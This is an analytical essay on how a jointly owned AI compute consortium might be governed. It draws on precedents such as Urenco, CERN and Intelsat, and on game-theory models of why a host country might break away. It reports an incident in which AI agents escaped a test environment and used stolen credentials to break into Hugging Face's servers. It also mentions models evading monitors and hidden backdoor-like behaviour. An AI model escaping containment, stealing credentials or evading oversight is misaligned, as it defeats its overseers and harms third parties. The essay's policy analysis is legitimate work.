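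The Urenco governments share secrets with one another that they keep from everyone else. The full text of the Treaty of Almelo is in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1970). Under the treaty, inventions from the joint research belong to the joint companies. The partners follow a common policy on what to classify, and a government that receives a secret document from another cannot lower its classification without the sender's consent.

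If one partner's secrets leak in another partner's country, that country must tell the owner without delay. This duty did little good in Khan's case. That country also has sole charge of any criminal investigation. An AI consortium should not copy this last rule, because the host might end up investigating a leak that its own intelligence service had arranged.

| | CERN | ITER | Urenco |
|---|---|---|---|
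| Results | Published | Published after a delay | Classified where sensitive |
| What members already knew | They may withhold it for security reasons | Trade secrets can stay inside the parts they supply | Licensed to the joint companies |
| A member that leaves | Can still read the results | Keeps its licences | Stays bound by the secrecy rules |

Urenco has lasted more than fifty years with a classified technology, so a consortium does not have to be open to survive. People often contrast secretive AI companies with CERN, but this counts against a jointly owned cluster only if openness gives CERN's members some protection that a secretive consortium would lack.

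### What openness does for the partners

Members of an open laboratory can easily check one another's claims. When CERN announced the Higgs boson in 2012, two teams had found it separately with different detectors, and physicists anywhere could study their papers. At Urenco, far fewer people can check claims this way because doing so requires clearance.

Open publication also makes it pointless to hoard results. A CERN member that withheld a result would gain a few months' lead at most, and a host country that seized the laboratory would learn little that wasn't already published.

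Open publication also helps keep staff independent of the host country. CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government, and the members have promised not to influence them. Such promises would be weak on their own, but a physicist's career also depends on the opinion of physicists in many countries, and anyone who hid a result to please the host would risk losing their respect. An engineer who works on a secret training method is known mainly to one employer, and so has more to lose by offending it.

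CERN gives up little to get these benefits, because a government can read every paper from the LHC and still not have a collider. If an AI consortium published its model's weights, anyone with enough chips could run the model. The host would then have less reason to seize the cluster, since it could not keep the model for itself. But the partners would also have given a potential weapon to every government outside the consortium, and a country could have the model without paying for it. The partners would depend on one another only for chips and for the next model.

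### What AI developers disclose

AI developers used to be more open. In 2020 OpenAI published the number of weights in its GPT-3 model and the mix of text used to train it. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld both, along with the training method, the hardware and the amount of computing. It cited competition and safety. The leading closed developers have mostly done the same since.

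| | Closed frontier models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Very little, usually not even the number of weights | Anyone can read it from the files |
| Training data | Broad categories | Usually broad categories too |
| Compute | Rarely a figure, so outsiders estimate it | Some developers give the chip-hours |
| Evaluations | Long reports on abilities and safety tests | Mostly results on abilities |

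Outsiders therefore know quite well what a closed model can do but very little about how its developer made it. Developers also choose most of the tests and decide which results to publish. Independent testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute partly correct this, but they largely rely on the developers' cooperation. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers must publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation that regulators can request.

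Chatham House expected a joint safety institute to have the same difficulty. The institute would probably not control the most capable models, so it would depend on companies for information about data, design and engineering that they prefer to keep secret. Even if the companies published their safety findings, the institute would learn of them late.

Joint ownership would weaken the commercial reason for this secrecy, because partners who own a model together have little to gain commercially by hiding its design from one another. A company that supplied the technology might still want to hide it. OpenAI's other reason, safety, would remain, because every additional person who knows how to train a dangerous model could pass that knowledge on.

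### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Secrecy rules can also hinder outside evaluators whom a company has invited in. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It did not go into detail, but denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) mentioned reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI-safety organisation.

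The researchers' account starts with an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said he was told that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

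According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni was doing "cross-company work" on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

An outsider cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a secrecy rule while doing honest safety work. In either case, OpenAI's rules limited what its staff could tell METR, even though OpenAI had asked METR to investigate.

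At a shared cluster, partners' engineers who warned their own governments about the host could likewise lose their jobs for mishandling sensitive information, and the other partners would struggle to find out whether that was the real reason. Colleagues who watched this happen might keep quiet the next time. The three researchers feared a similar effect at OpenAI, where they said communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

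A treaty could reduce the danger by listing what staff may always report and to whom, and by preventing the host from dismissing them. At CERN, the council of member states has the final power to appoint and dismiss staff, though it can delegate that power. An AI consortium would still need rules against careless disclosure, because an employee who decides alone what is safe to share could reveal a training method by mistake.

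### What partners need to see

Partners who can inspect everything in the cluster can learn enough to build a dangerous model at home, but if the host shows them nothing, they have to trust its account of how it trained the model and how it uses it. Centrifuge inspectors can mostly avoid this trade-off by sampling uranium. In AI, how hard it is to avoid depends on what the partners want to check.

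| What partners want to check | What they need to see | What they could take home |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the model is | Its answers to tests, with the filters off | Answers that could help train a copy |
| Whether the host uses it as agreed | Records of requests and answers | Other users' secrets |
| Whether its training was as declared | Code and training data | The training method |
| Whether the host built in hidden behaviour that favours itself | The weights, code and training data | Everything needed to run or rebuild it |

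Partners who mainly fear misuse by the host can do the first two checks without seeing the weights or the training method. They would need access to the host's records, but would not learn from them how to build a model. Hidden behaviour is much harder to rule out. Partners would need the most sensitive material to look for it, and might still miss it, because nobody can yet reliably detect such behaviour from a large model's weights.

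Chatham House warns that researchers may need enough access to copy a model even to design good tests for it. That access could hurt the developer's business and let the model spread before anyone has tested it properly. Research into how models work internally is less of a problem because it may not need the latest models.

### Tiered access

One compromise is to keep most research open and restrict the dangerous part. The International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes this in *CERN for AI*, its plan for a European institution costing €30 to €35 billion over three years, and calls it "multi-level security". The lower tier would hold most of the research and be open to outside collaborators, protected at RAND's levels SL1 to SL2. The upper tier, at SL3 to SL4, would hold models that cross the institution's own danger thresholds and some cybersecurity work. Governments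 would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards before they saw anything in the upper tier, and new members might also have to meet rule-of-law standards.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) adds rules for releasing models. The institution would start by publishing its weights. It would license the weights of riskier models to qualified firms, and share only the outputs of the most dangerous ones. Upper-tier research would almost always stay with in-house teams, while universities and other partners across Europe could do much of the rest. Openness would be the default, and hiding information without a clear security reason could end a programme.

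The tiers would help prevent theft and let the institution admit countries that the founders only partly trusted. However, the security levels look too low. The think tank expects attacks from both criminal groups and leading cyber powers, but its immediate priority is SL3, which should stop the criminals but not the cyber powers.

Tiering is a weaker defence against the host. The most sensitive in-house work would take place at a central facility, so the host would have the most dangerous models on its soil. The board of member governments would receive quarterly reports and stay out of daily operations, and a separate board would focus its audits on strategy. A prepared host could misuse a finished model within days, long before the next quarterly report.

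The institution's leadership would also decide each programme's tier. Under pressure from the host, it could move a suspicious programme into the upper tier, where fewer people would see it. The Treaty of Almelo stops a government from lowering the classification of a partner's document, but a consortium whose members worry about the host also needs protection against too much secrecy.

Each partner could therefore keep a few cleared people in every tier who have the right to report home. This would resemble Urenco's original arrangement, in which the technology was secret from outsiders but not from the owners. The partners would have to accept that some of these people would eventually go home knowing how to train the model.

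More of the work would also move into the upper tier over time, because more models would cross the danger thresholds as they became more capable. A country admitted only to the lower tier would receive less each year of what it had joined to get.

### Joint safety research with separate models

Governments could instead share safety research and let each country or company keep its own models, so a host would have no shared frontier model to seize. ITER's intellectual property rules would suit such a programme fairly well, because members could share new findings free of charge and keep the trade secrets they brought with them. They could also publish tests and accident reports, as CERN publishes its results.

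Some safety findings would still be too dangerous to publish. For example, a detailed account of how a model evaded its monitors could help someone make another model do the same. Safety researchers would also work further from the companies that build the models, and Chatham House worries that this would make it harder for them to spot risks. It adds that some people may be less keen to work for a public body that lags behind in understanding and accessing the most capable systems.

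Shared safety research would be most useful to governments that mainly fear accidents. A government that fears being cut off by American or Chinese suppliers would still have to buy its models from those suppliers.

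## Governments as shareholders and companies as owners

Those suppliers are companies, and they have nearly everything an AI consortium would need: the leading models, most of the chips, and the people who know how to train the next model. When Urenco, CERN and ITER began, governments were already paying for most of the enrichment, particle physics and fusion research in their countries, so a treaty between governments covered the people and machines that mattered. A treaty on AI might cover neither unless the companies joined too.

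### Who owns the older consortia

The British and Dutch states each own a third of Urenco, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, share the rest. The British, Dutch and German governments oversee the company through a Joint Committee, which decides unanimously. CERN and ITER have no shareholders. CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to their national incomes, so Germany pays about a fifth of the budget, but each country has one vote. The European Union covers about 45% of ITER's construction cost, and the other six members cover about 9% each.

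Joint consent is simplest when the owner of a facility has also signed the treaty. If the Dutch government objects to a new use for the centrifuges, it can vote against that use both on the committee and as a shareholder.

State ownership also makes it easier to determine who broke the agreement. Under international law, a state is responsible for its own agencies and for companies acting on its instructions, but generally not for what a private company decides by itself. If a private operator let the host state's intelligence service use a shared cluster, the host could deny having ordered this, and the partners would have to settle that question before agreeing on penalties.

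A government can have a veto over a company without owning shares in it. The German government owns none of the German third of Urenco, yet it has the same vote as Britain and the Netherlands, because the treaty gives it a seat on the committee and the German plant needs German licences. In 2013 the British government announced that it would sell its third. No sale followed, but the plan was feasible only because Britain's treaty powers did not depend on its shares.

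Governments can also agree to accept responsibility for what their companies do. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their national activities in space, even when private firms carry them out, and requires states to authorise and supervise those firms. An AI treaty could copy this rule so that a host state could not excuse a breach by blaming the cluster's operator.

### What governments could afford

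Buying control outright would be very expensive. The €30 to €35 billion that the International Center for Future Generations wants for its European institution comes to about €11 billion a year. That is many times CERN's annual budget but a little over 1% of the nearly $1 trillion that Epoch AI expects the world to spend on AI chips and data centres in 2026, most of it private.

In principle, the money would still cover the $20.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading cluster's hardware in 2028, with some left for staff and electricity. But the institution would soon have to pay for new chips to keep up.

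A group of rich governments could therefore own a serious laboratory without help from companies. But it would probably need private money to own several large clusters and keep renewing them, and investors who provide most of the funding will expect most of the control.

### Europe's AI gigafactories

The European Union is building its large AI clusters this way. In July 2026 it invited bids to build up to seven gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of European and national money and at least €20 billion expected from private investors, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. The total is close to the estimate for the single European institution, but private investors would provide two-thirds of it.

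A regulation adopted in January 2026 caps the EU's contribution at 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment. The participating states must contribute at least as much as the EU. Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou (2026) call the EU a "minority tenant" in *The AI Gigafactory*. They calculate that private partners would cover about 66% of the construction cost and all the running costs, and would get most of the computing time in return.

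"Tenant" now seems about right as a description of the public role. The regulation offered governments two ways to contribute. If they helped pay for the equipment, the EU would own a proportional share of it for at least five years, according to Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* (2026). The July tender used the other option, in which governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU's purchases may cost no more than the equivalent of the same 17%.

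The three largest projects could each receive up to €1 billion from the EU, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. If that covers 17% of the cost of a project's computing equipment, the equipment costs about €5.9 billion. If the states add another €1 billion, the companies must pay the remaining €3.9 billion plus the running costs, and they must pay before the governments do.

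Governments that buy computing time have much less say than governments that own a plant. Urenco's owners can refuse a new use for any of its centrifuges, whereas a customer mainly controls what runs during the hours it has bought. But if a host seized a gigafactory, the other customer governments could cancel their future purchases, while shareholders would already have spent their money. The lost revenue would first hurt the company running the site, and a determined host might accept that or compensate the company.

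The *Tender Specifications* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, also require each project to have a coordinator controlled by EU governments, companies or citizens. Data from the site's core work must stay in the EU and out of reach of foreign courts and security agencies. A project may have sites in several countries, but they must work as one system under one management, and at least one must be a full-scale gigafactory.

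These rules are meant to keep out governments such as those of the United States and China. They place each site under the law of an EU member state, which in practice will usually be the host country. They would give a Polish customer of a French gigafactory some protection from an American court order but none from a French one.

The protection from outsiders also has a gap. Open Future points out that large foreign cloud companies may become anchor customers, which commit early to buying a lot of capacity. The services they sell from that capacity may be exempt from the site's sovereignty rules. The sites may need this revenue because European demand alone may not fill them at first. An American cloud company could therefore become the largest user of a cluster that Europe subsidised to reduce its dependence on such companies.

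The sites may also be smaller than the original plans suggested. EuroHPC JU sets the minimum at 75,000 H100-equivalents for a moderate site and 100,000 for a large one. If four moderate and three large sites opened at the minimum size, they would have 600,000 H100-equivalents in total, about twice as many as Colossus 1. Bidders will probably offer more than the minimum, because the scoring rewards newer chips and the large sites are due to expand.

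Much of the public money is still uncertain. The EU has committed €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on its budget after 2027, which governments have not yet adopted. In November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for one of its two parts to February 2027 because some states had not finished their national budget procedures. By the launch, eighteen countries had signed the purchasing agreement, which committed them only to buying computer time. A treaty to own and renew a frontier cluster would require each of them to pay more, for longer.

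### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. It will combine public computing capacity with private investment in a new research laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding is over €1 billion and that the laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

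Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) adds that the seven countries would pool 100 million GPU-hours a year. AI agents write the site's articles and no person reads them before publication, so the figure remains unconfirmed until EFAI or one of the governments publishes it.

If it is right, EFAI would have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running day and night, less than half as many as Jupiter has. A single training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 70% of a year's allowance on chips like those in the earlier examples. That allowance would be large for a university group but far too small to keep up with OpenAI. Le Fil IA reports that the laboratory will study new AI architectures, including models of the physical world, and such research can begin with smaller experiments.

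The governments might contribute more to EFAI than the companies do. At the March 2026 H100 rental price of $2.35 an hour, 100 million hours a year would be worth $235 million, or nearly $1.2 billion over five years. The companies' contribution is €800 million. Governments that provide most of the computing can also withhold it, which gives them a stronger position than the gigafactories' customers have.

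However, EFAI would be a poor test of whether joint ownership can restrain a host. It is a non-profit laboratory for open research, so a host would have little reason to seize it, as with CERN. If its computing hours come from public machines in several countries, no single host would hold all of those machines.

### Intelsat and its private manager

The best evidence that companies and a treaty can work together comes from Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. As Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes, the United States passed a law in 1962 creating COMSAT, a private company that would set up the network with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies held half its shares and the public held the other half. The president appointed three of its 15 directors.

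In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to own a communications satellite system, which COMSAT managed for them. Each member's share of the votes depended on how much it was expected to use the system. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without its support.

It could not decide everything alone, though. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, so it had to win over at least one European country. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay such decisions but not block them permanently.

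Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969. The members then renegotiated, as the founding agreement required. From 1973, the new terms capped the American vote at 40%, regardless of how much the United States used the network, and required COMSAT to hand over management by 1979. The strongest partner gave up its majority through an agreed procedure, which is an encouraging precedent for a consortium that would need American companies.

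The United States accepted these limits partly because it needed foreign consent. A telephone call by satellite needs a ground station at each end, and Intelsat's members had the right to own the stations on their territory. If the United States had taken the satellites for itself, it would have had few foreign stations to connect them to. The armed forces also built separate systems, so the country's main military satellites were not the shared ones.

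An AI cluster has neither feature. It would work just as well for its host after the partners had left, and the host's army and tax office might want to use the same model. Forethought acknowledges that AI has more important military uses, and adds that the United States needs its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. The second point is plausible for chips, but allies that help make them could mainly restrict future supplies, whereas a country could immediately cut off its part of the satellite network by closing its ground station.

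COMSAT was also easier to bring into a treaty than OpenAI or Anthropic would be. Congress created it for this purpose, and it had no rival product to protect. Today's developers have investors, customers and competing models, and would want a good price for putting any of those models under a committee of governments.

### Buying shares instead of signing a treaty

Governments could avoid that negotiation by investing in the companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies and encouraging people and governments worldwide to buy their shares. Even rival powers could invest, with each country limited to perhaps 20%. Bostrom presents this as a more complete version of what already exists and does not claim great confidence in it.

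The proposal relies on property rights, which have a longer track record than any new AI institution would have. Bostrom reasons that if powerful people in many countries own part of a company, they will resist attempts to confiscate it, including by their own government. The host country would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could also put some of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort if the host broke its promises.

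Investors could buy shares much sooner than governments could ratify a treaty, and foreign owners would receive part of the profits. But Bostrom's safeguards mostly protect investors' property, and a host government can misuse a model without taking any of it. The host could leave shares and dividends untouched while ordering the company to work for its intelligence service, and the foreign shareholders might never find out. Bostrom also leaves the host free to block products and accepts that it may restrict sales to other countries.

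Host governments sometimes override foreign owners. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker. It feared that the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which finished most of the company's chips, and carmakers began to run short. The Netherlands suspended its order in November.

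China did not recover everything, because a Dutch court had separately taken control of the company away from its Chinese owner. But the factories on its soil gave China far more leverage than the shares did. This supports Bostrom's suggestion of putting data centres abroad more than it supports relying on wide shareholding.

### The host's power over its companies

A government can also give orders to a company it owns no part of. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had expressly ruled out a licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that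 the government now has a licensing system in practice.

Companies own AI models only as far as their home governments allow, so the usual contrast between state-controlled enrichment and company-controlled AI is too simple. The US government had no seat on Anthropic's board but still took the company's best models off the market for 19 days.

This power would help the partners in a consortium if the company running the cluster misused it. A host that wanted to keep its promises could order the company to stop, faster than the partners could win a lawsuit. The power would also help if the misbehaving host were another country. If a European host seized a cluster built with American chips, Washington could cut off new chips and technical support.

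If the United States were the host, the same power would make seizure easier. The US government could order an American operator to cut off the partners, or to give an American agency priority, without sending anyone to the building. It could also present the order as ordinary law enforcement. The partners would then be arguing about whether an export rule was legitimate when they needed to be deciding how to respond.

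A private operator might still slow a host down. Its managers could lose foreign customers, they can go to court, and some of their staff might refuse to help or warn the partners. A government that runs the cluster through its own agency faces fewer such obstacles. The June withdrawal is a reason not to count on much resistance, though staff might take a greater risk to avoid helping with repression than to avoid withdrawing a product.

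The partners could ask the host to agree by treaty that no export rule, emergency law or national security order applies to the shared cluster or its operator without joint consent. ITER's agreement, by contrast, lets every member keep its own export controls. The host would also have to write the promise into its own law, or its courts might enforce such an order anyway. A government planning a seizure could still break the promise, but it could no longer claim that it was only applying its ordinary laws. The partners could also agree in advance that any such order counts as a breach.

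## The incentive to break away

Calling an act a breach deters a government only if it fears the consequences. Critics of AI agreements doubt that a government would. They expect the first country to build very advanced AI to gain a large and lasting advantage, and they think one country could build it alone and that no later penalty could outweigh the advantage. If they are right, an agreement might hold for years while little is at stake and then fail when it is most needed.

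Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) write in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that most criticism of a moratorium on superintelligence takes roughly this form. The critics usually have the United States and China in mind, but the same reasoning could tempt the host of a shared cluster to break away.

### Agreements that pay every year

In a standard game theory model, two partners choose each year whether to keep an agreement or break it. A partner gets R if both keep it, T (for temptation) if only that partner breaks it, P if both break it, and S if only the other partner breaks it. If T > R > P > S, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In any single year, each partner does better by breaking the agreement, although both would be better off if both kept it.

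Partners who expect to meet again can threaten to stop cooperating for good after a breach. A partner that keeps the agreement then gets R every year, while one that breaks it gets T once and P in every later year. The discount factor, δ, measures how much next year's payoff counts compared with the same payoff now. Keeping the agreement is worth R/(1 − δ) and breaking it is worth T + δP/(1 − δ), so cooperation lasts if

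δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Suppose each round of cooperation is worth 10 to a government (R), and each round after cooperation collapses is worth 4 (P). If breaking the agreement brings 12, cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 0.25, which almost any government has. If it brings 100, cooperation needs at least 0.94. Governments also have to allow for the chance that there will be no next round. If there is a 20% chance each year that someone ends the game, even a perfectly patient government has a discount factor of at most 0.8.

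Selling enrichment is much like the case in which the host has little temptation to break away. At $200 per SWU, all the world's enrichment capacity would earn about $12.6 billion a year, a little over 1% of what the world is spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026. The plant at Almelo would earn about $1 billion of that before costs. A host that seized the plant would gain a modest business and probably lose many of its customers. A host would gain even less by seizing CERN, because CERN publishes its results.

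Enrichment plants can also make material for bombs, though, and the bomb was very valuable. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, models the nuclear arms race as a game in which building a bomb costs 1, and a state that has one while its rival does not can take 2 from the rival. A state that builds alone therefore gains 1 (T), each state gets 0 if neither builds (R), and each loses 1 if both build (P), so cooperation would need a discount factor of at least 0.5. The race also continued after the United States built the first bomb, and the American monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

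Urenco's peaceful history is weak evidence that joint ownership can hold back a government that badly wants to break away. Neither Urenco nor Eurodif tested this properly. Britain and France already had nuclear weapons. West Germany and the Netherlands were under American protection, which made a bomb of their own less valuable and gave them something to lose by building one.

### One prize, one decision

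In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) argue that the standard repeated game misses an important feature of AGI, which is that the game ends once somebody develops it. If the winner's partners can no longer punish it, the threat that supported cooperation disappears.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a partner owns 15% of the consortium. If the partner stays and the consortium wins, it gets 15. If it leaves, it has a 30% chance of winning the full 100 but loses 10 for breaking the agreement. Leaving is therefore worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20, so the partner leaves. Fairly small changes to these numbers reverse the result. For example, with a 20% chance of winning alone, leaving would be worth only 10, and the partner would stay.

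| Case | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% share, 30% chance, cost of 10 | 15 | 20 | Leave |
| The cost rises to 20 | 15 | 10 | Stay |
| The chance falls to 20% | 15 | 10 | Stay |
| The share rises to 25% | 25 | 20 | Stay |
| Leaving adds a 2% risk of a disaster that costs 300 | 15 | 14 | Stay |
| The prize rises to 1,000 and the cost stays at 10 | 150 | 290 | Leave |

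In general, a partner leaves if its chance of winning alone exceeds its share of the prize by more than the penalty for breach divided by the value of the prize. A fixed penalty therefore deters less as the prize grows. With a prize of 1,000, the partners would need a penalty above 150 to keep this member. If the prize were lasting military dominance, no ordinary economic sanction would be large enough.

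The example favors the consortium by assuming it is sure to win. If its chance of winning were 80%, staying would be worth only 12.

William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a joint project in which the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders would share 15%, or slightly less than 2% each on average. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 10, one of those eight would leave if its chance of winning alone were above 12%, but hardly any of them could win alone. The United States would need a chance above 62%. It already has most of the world's compute, so it might well think its chances were good enough to leave. MacAskill gives it a majority mainly because it would be unlikely to join for less.

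Abraham and colleagues also model the years before the prize arrives. Two equally strong countries choose between careful development and a faster, riskier kind. If AGI arrives, the country that built it gets the larger payoff, and both countries suffer if either was racing. If it does not arrive, both collect ordinary returns from the AI they have. In the simplest version, where each country picks a strategy and sticks to it, mutual care is stable if

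((1 − p) / p) × (G − c) < C − F

p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, G is what a country expects to gain by racing while the other is careful, and c is the loss from the extra danger. C − F is how much more a country earns in the meantime if both are careful than if it races alone.

Suppose G exceeds c by 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, cooperation has to bring an extra 1.1 per round for the agreement to hold. If the chance is 50%, it has to bring an extra 10, even though nothing else has changed. This is good support for the claim that agreements fail when they matter most. But if the harm from the danger is greater than a country's expected gain, so that c exceeds G, the left side is negative. The agreement can then hold however near AGI is, as long as cooperation brings at least as much as breaking away in the meantime.

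### How near the prize may be

Recent evidence suggests that the chance of AGI arriving in any given year has risen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

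Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would choose AI researchers over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. As recently as the spring, one of them had expected an easier milestone, the automation of coding, in mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

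Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

These dates are uncertain. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say there may be errors in their modelling. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November at less than 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model, and they have no firm explanation of what went wrong. But the earlier forecasts were too slow, so the error gives a consortium little reason to expect more time.

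Automated research could also make breaking away more rewarding, because the best model would help build the next one. If a host kept progressing at 1.7 times the unaided rate while its former partners lost their AI help, it would gain about eight months on them every year. Partners who had kept a copy of the model and enough chips would speed up too, so the host's lead would grow much less.

### Whether the lead would last

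The winner might not keep its advantage. The same forecasters think that if an American company trained such a system soon, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the weights. Even without theft, the lead could be short, since the best open-weight models have usually been only months behind the closed ones. Abraham and colleagues add that later developers may benefit from the first one's work, which could make it better to come second.

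A shorter lead makes the prize smaller. In the earlier example, if the prize falls from 100 to below about 67, the partner stays, because a 30% chance of winning it no longer makes up for what the partner would lose by leaving.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two further objections to the fear that superintelligence could cancel out an enemy's nuclear weapons by finding its submarines or building a perfect missile defence. Both come from the political scientist James Fearon, who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. He also argues that even brilliant inventions have to go through procurement and production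 before an army can use them.

Fearon's argument about production is hard to dismiss for ships and missiles but weaker for software, which a host can use as soon as it works. The recent cyber tests suggest that a few months' lead can decide whether an attack succeeds. Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that states might act rashly in a crisis even if their fear of a first strike were unjustified. The incentive to break away likewise depends on what the host believes it could win, so a government that wrongly expected a decisive advantage would still seize the cluster.

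### Whether one partner could win alone

Most partners probably could not break away, because they would have too few chips. A host that seized the whole cluster would start from a much better position, but its share of the world's compute would soon shrink if it could get no more chips.

The United States is the exception, since it could carry on without its partners. But its companies depend on foreign suppliers for chips and the machines that make them. MacAskill therefore includes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany among the founders, alongside America's usual intelligence partners. Together, these countries could threaten to stop supplying the United States, sell to China instead, close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it, or build a rival system.

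A supply cut takes effect slowly, however. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, a host could reach its goal before it felt the shortage, using the chips it already had. The partners would then have the least leverage when they most needed it, unless they had threatened the cut early enough to stop the seizure.

Partners could also make breaking away less attractive by responding quickly. Aarne and Petrie judge an agreement's stability by how much the first country to defect improves its chance of winning the race. If the others find out at once and start racing too, the defector gains little. In the earlier example, a response that cut the host's chance of winning from 30% to below 25% would be enough to keep the host in the consortium.

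### When the danger keeps everyone in

In several recent models, racing can be a bad choice even for a purely selfish country, because the winner might lose control of what it builds. The LessWrong essay derives a threshold for when this happens. A country whose rival has paused gains nothing by racing once the risk of disaster reaches W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster. The threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad.

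Above the threshold, each country prefers to pause if it trusts the other to pause too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this a trust dilemma. It argues that anyone who believes superintelligence would bring decisive military power should also expect a race for it to risk war between great powers and loss of control over the AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

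*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing AI firms that lose all their future profits if disaster strikes. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival does not. In between, either racing or slowing down can be stable. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival races earns only about 1.5% less than if it also raced, but that difference is enough to make it race. Trust is easier to establish if each firm can see what the other is doing.

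In the middle range, restraint also depends on how soon each firm learns what the other has built. If a firm can hide a new model long enough, its lead can make cheating worthwhile. A consortium has an advantage over separate firms because the partners' own staff can see a model long before its release.

Roussel and colleagues find that countries are most tempted to race when they are almost level, and less tempted when the winner's advantage is smaller. This is a problem for a consortium, because sharing the same model and methods brings its members closer to level. Most members would still be behind the host in chips.

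All these models concern the danger of building a new and more powerful system, which leaves a gap when they are applied to a shared cluster. A host that seizes a finished AI model to spy on its neighbours or its own citizens does not have to take that risk, so fear of losing control does little to restrain it.

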